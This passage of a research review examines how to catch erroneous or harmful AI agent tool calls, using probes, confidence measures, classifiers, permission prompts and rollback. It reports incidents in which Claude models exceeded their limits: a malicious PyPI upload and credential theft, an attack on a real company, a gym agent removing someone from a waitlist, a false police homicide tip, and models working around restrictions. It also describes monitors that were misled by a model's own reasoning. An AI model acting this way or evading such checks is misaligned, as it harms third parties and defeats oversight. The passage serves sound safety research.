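When an agent's hidden states were more similar across runs of the same question, the number of steps it took varied less (a correlation of −0.35). Two other models showed the same pattern. But runs that retrieve the same documents will naturally have similar hidden states and behave alike. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variation better (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the link with hidden states almost vanished. On the harder half of the questions, there was no link even before they controlled for overlap.

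Similarity also failed to distinguish correct answers from consistently wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. An agent that reads the same misleading page in every run will look just as consistent as one that reads the right page.

Hidden states from only three unfinished runs per question predicted whether the agent's behaviour would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.81. That figure probably comes from the easier version of the test, which leaves out the middle 60 percent of questions. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its behaviour 28 percent less variable than adding neutral text of the same length, but didn't make the agent more accurate. The experiments recorded no case of an agent rejecting evidence that would have corrected it, so they measure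 settling but don't show that any of it was premature.

### Errors in the finished call

Once a model has finished writing a tool call, a probe can read the action itself. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the last token of tool calls from 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. After they excluded the models that made the most errors, most of the rest had AUROCs above 0.80, and AUROCs were about 0.06 higher for 70-billion-parameter models than for those with around 8 billion.

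The errors included arguments of the right type but the wrong value, which ordinary software checks can't detect. Probes trained on some kinds of error, such as wrong values, also worked on others, such as invented tool names, with AUROCs above 0.75 for many models. But each test set had only 225 calls. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would make about 22 errors, so the individual scores are rough.

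Invented tool names are rare in stronger models and easy to catch without a probe. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent and Intra-Family Non-Monotonic*, found none in 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models. The highest rate among Qwen3 models was 1.87 percent. Checking each name against the list of available tools, and asking the model to try again if the name was missing, removed all the invented names. Wrong values are harder to catch. If an agent deletes the newest backup by mistake, for example, the file is real and the command is valid.

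Studies disagree about whether the model's output probabilities reveal such errors. *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that they hardly do. The paper compares two measures of confidence, the probability of the call's tokens and the agreement between five sampled calls, with a probe on the hidden states of the finished call. For the confidence measures, a score below 0.5 means the model was more confident when it was wrong.

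| Model | Token probability | Agreement of five samples | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.615 | 0.505 | 0.947 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.579 | 0.512 | 0.948 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.672 | 0.180 | 0.967 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.346 | 0.500 | 0.882 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the confidence measures, but that range covers only the first three rows. The measures look even less dependable in the other two rows, because Gemma's self-agreement was higher when its call was wrong. Detectors that used only the model's attention patterns did about as well as the hidden-state probes, and combining the two didn't help.

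Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, found the opposite ranking. They trained probes on normal AgentDojo runs of three models, then tested them on normal runs and under three kinds of attack. Entropy, averaged over the tokens of the call, beat the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition, but most of the gaps were too small to be statistically reliable. After correction for 72 comparisons, six remained significant, all for Qwen2.5-14B under the "system override" attack. In that setting, the probe scored 0.431, worse than guessing, and entropy scored 0.758.

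Noël and colleagues' probe read hidden states after the call was finished, while Bhandari and Lingthep's read them at the last token before the call began. Bhandari and Lingthep's entropy measure covered the call itself, so it used information that their probe lacked. Their probe was also trained on only 1,027 examples across the three models, and it used the last layer, although Yeats and colleagues found that middle to late layers work best.

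None of this explains why output probabilities were near chance in most of one study and scored 0.72 to 0.82 in the other. The kind of error may account for some of the difference. Noël and colleagues tested single calls, while Bhandari and Lingthep counted any departure from a reference sequence of calls as an error, including a wrong order or an extra call. Output probabilities may reflect an agent's uncertainty about what to do next but not a wrong file name that it fills in confidently.

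## Stopping an agent before an action takes effect

An agent's action takes effect when the surrounding program executes the tool call, which can be well after the model has written the wrong token. Suppose an agent is writing a 40-token command that would mistakenly delete the newest backup. The wrong file name starts at token 15, and a detector reacts at token 30. In a chat, the user would already have read the wrong name. But the agent's command hasn't run yet, so the backup still exists, and the program can discard the call if it holds every call until it is complete.

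### Four places for a check

A program can check an agent before the agent reasons about its next step, while it reasons, once it has written the tool call, or after the call has run.

| Place | What the check can use | When a warning can come | What a stop can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | The request and all earlier results | Before the call exists | The whole action |
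| During the reasoning | The plan so far | Before the call exists | The whole action |
| At the finished call | The exact tool and arguments | After the wrong token, before execution | The whole action |
| After the result | What the action did | Seconds to months after execution | Only later actions |

A check at any of the first three places can prevent harm equally well, but a check at the finished call has the most information. Before the reasoning, a check can only predict a mistake. During the reasoning, the plan may still change, so stopping then will sometimes interrupt a run that would have turned out fine. At the finished call, the program can also look things up, for example by comparing the date of the file in the delete command with the dates of the other backups. This works even if the model's hidden states contain no trace of the mistake.

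In Sinha's experiments, predicting a harmful tool call one or two steps ahead required a trained classifier, which made many mistakes. Once the model had written the call, a simple rule about which tools were unsafe was enough to catch it. But Sinha counted only cases where the agent chose a harmful tool, and such a rule would miss an agent that uses a permitted tool on the wrong file.

Early signals are still useful for deciding how closely to check the agent's next actions. If a probe classifies a situation as risky, the program can revoke the agent's permission to delete files or send the next call to a slower, more thorough check.

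### What can be undone

Whether an action is reversible depends on the surrounding system as well as the command. Deleting a file is reversible if a copy exists. Publishing something usually isn't, because other people may act on it before anyone takes it down.

During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The test was supposed to be cut off from the internet but was misconfigured. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. PyPI's security systems removed it, according to The Decoder, but only after it had stolen a security company's credentials, which the model used to get further into that company's systems.

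Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, describes a user who asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another person from a waitlist, which the user hadn't asked for. The gym can restore that person's place only if somebody notices before the class.

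Developers can also delay when an action becomes irreversible. An email program can hold an outgoing message for ten minutes before sending it, and a coding agent can edit a copy of the software while the original stays in use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they merge into the main version.

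Checking calls one at a time can miss calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. If an agent deletes all ten backups one by one, a check that looks only at the current call may approve every deletion, because it doesn't track how many copies remain. A check that counts the remaining copies would stop the tenth deletion. Mythos 5's route to PyPI also included ordinary steps, such as finding a free email provider and registering an account. These steps look suspicious only when compared with the task, which was to retrieve a secret from one fictional target.

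If the early calls only prepare for the harm, stopping the last one is enough. But if an agent leaks a customer list one email at a time, it will have done some of the harm before there is a pattern to detect.

### False alarms over a long task

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful, and a check stops 90 percent of harmful calls and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 calls:

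| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Allowed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

share of stops that are justified = 90 / 1,089 ≈ 8%

A 200-call task would be wrongly halted about twice on average. If every halt ended the task, only about 13 percent of entirely harmless 200-call tasks would finish.

The check still prevents a lot of harm. If harmful calls occur independently, about 18 percent of 200-call tasks would include at least one. With the check in place, and if the agent can continue after a false alarm, the agent would execute a harmful call in about 2 percent of these tasks.

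Agents already make this many calls in some tasks. In usage data for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic found that a prompt leads to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, and that a typical session has about four prompts. A session of 40 calls would have a one in three chance of at least one wrong stop.

Serious errors may also be rarer than one in 1,000. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, reports that fewer than 0.01 percent of outputs worked around a restriction. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 percent of the stops in this example would be justified.

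Checking only irreversible actions greatly reduces the number of wrong stops. If 10 of the 200 calls are irreversible and include all the harmful ones, one checked call in 50 is harmful. The same check then makes about one wrong stop in every ten tasks, and 65 percent of its stops are justified.

A second, slower check can also review the alarms from the first. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes searching its records for past incidents this way. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. In a live system, only the flagged calls would have to wait for the second check.

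The effect of a false alarm depends on what the program does next. Asking a person takes time and attention. Telling the model to reconsider takes less of both, but may make it abandon a correct step, as Theron's low-confidence tags did.

### Whether an alarm arrives within the call

Itkin's recurrent detectors took 11 to 13 tokens, on average, to flag the hallucinations they caught. If every alarm took exactly 12 tokens and an error were equally likely to start at any token of a 40-token tool call, the alarm would come before the end of the call for the 70 percent of errors that start at token 28 or earlier. But these detectors caught only 24 to 30 percent of onsets, so an alarm would arrive in time for roughly one error in five.

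For a short call, the low share of errors caught is a bigger problem than the delay before an alarm. Itkin's average delay was 56 to 66 tokens, longer than a whole 40-token call, but this average counts each missed error as a delay until the end of the text. The alarms that did occur came after about a dozen tokens. Itkin's texts were also about 120 tokens long, so each miss added far more to the average than it could in a 40-token call.

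The false-alarm rate makes this harder. Itkin's 1 percent is a rate per token, and at that rate a harmless 40-token call has a 33 percent chance of setting off an alarm. The 200-call example assumed 1 percent per call, which requires about one false alarm in 4,000 tokens instead of one in 100. In Itkin's formula the delay grows with the logarithm of this budget:

ln(4,000) / ln(100) ≈ 1.8

The 11 to 13 tokens would become about 20 to 23, and an alarm would come before the end of the call only if the error started in roughly the first half. These figures are rough because Itkin didn't test the detectors on tool calls.

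Holding the call removes the deadline but doesn't supply more evidence. If the wrong file name starts at token 35, a detector that accumulates evidence token by token has six tokens to work with, however long the program waits. During the wait, the program can instead run a probe on the last token of the finished call, as Yeats and colleagues did, or have a second model compare the call with the user's request.

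### Checks in deployed agents

The simplest check is a permission prompt, where the program shows the user the finished call and waits for approval before running it. This works poorly when an agent takes many actions. Judging by Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users make about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. If they had to approve every action, they would face about ten approvals for each prompt they write, and would likely stop reading them. Permission prompts are probably more useful if the program saves them for irreversible actions.

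A classifier can screen tool calls without waiting for a person to review them. In August 2026, after disclosing that its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic described a new classifier for its internal cybersecurity tests. It looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before this, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

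Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught three of the incidents: the PyPI upload, an attack by Claude Opus 4.7 on a real company, and a break-in by an internal research model.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New blocking classifier | Before the call runs | Catches such behaviour reliably |
| Cybersecurity classifiers in Claude Fable 5 | While the model reads and writes | Would have blocked all three |
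| Classifiers in Claude Code's "auto mode" | Before a dangerous action | Would have blocked two |
| Monitors that read transcripts, including the reasoning | After the run | Would have caught two, missing the PyPI upload |

Anthropic built the blocking classifier in response to these incidents, so its success on them is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be. The test also covers only harmful runs, so it can't show how often these safeguards would interrupt legitimate work.

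Rollback is a fallback for when these checks fail. The program saves the state of the files before the agent starts and restores it if something goes wrong. This can undo a bad edit or deletion within the saved folder, but not a sent email or a change on somebody else's computer. Rollback is therefore much more useful in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains the agent's effects.

### The false police tip

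Most of these checks were missing or ineffective in a case that Anthropic disclosed on October 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

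Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the incident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

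According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general.

The model submitted the tip on July 18. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found it in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on the Wednesday before the report came out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They also found that the tip had never reached investigators because the website's spam filter, which nobody had designed for this purpose, had blocked it.

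A check on the finished form could have stopped the tip, because by then the text contained a language model's eyewitness claim about a description that didn't exist. A program that held every form submission on a real website for approval wouldn't have needed to read the text.

It is less clear that a signal inside the model would have helped. The model's task was to make up examples and carry them out, so it may have treated the eyewitness account as suitable sample text. In that case, its hidden states might have shown that the account was invented but not that submitting it was an error.

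Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. An agent may therefore respond to a single blocked call by looking for another route, which is a reason to end the task after a serious alarm, as Anthropic's new classifier does.

After the discovery, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and classifiers.

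### When the model doesn't treat the action as wrong

Every method that reads errors from a model's internal state can work only if the model represents the action as wrong, or at least doubtful. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents suggest three ways this condition can fail.

Claude Opus 4.7 may not have registered any error when it attacked a real company during a test. Its reasoning correctly identified the company as real. But the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the test network, so the model assumed the attack was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its mistake was about permission, which a probe trained on factual errors may not detect.

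The Decoder reports that Mythos 5 called publishing the package "NOT okay" in its reasoning, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Analysis of its hidden states weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. A detector might therefore have picked up some doubt, even though this doubt didn't stop the model.

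The internal research model stopped as soon as it registered that its targets were real. But when Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued the attack in most of the new samples, so the original stop may have been luck.

A monitor can also repeat the model's mistake. The monitors that read Mythos 5's reasoning missed the PyPI upload because the reasoning convinced them that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take the outputs as evidence of a real system. This suggests using at least one check that judges the action without reading the agent's justification for it. Such a check would be poor at detecting harmful sequences of actions, because that requires the history, so a program may also need a check that reads the history.

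In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Both newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on real systems.

Rules enforced outside the model don't depend on what it believes. A network that blocks outside connections stops an upload to PyPI whether or not the model thinks PyPI is real. Anthropic believes none of its four cybersecurity incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Sinha describes a more selective system called CaMeL. It determines from the user's request what the agent may do, then blocks unauthorised actions even if the agent later reads a planted instruction.

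Rules also have gaps. A configuration mistake left the test environments open, and the instructions for the web-page task listed forbidden actions but didn't mention forms. A program that allowed only listed actions would have blocked the police tip by default, along with harmless actions that nobody had thought to list.
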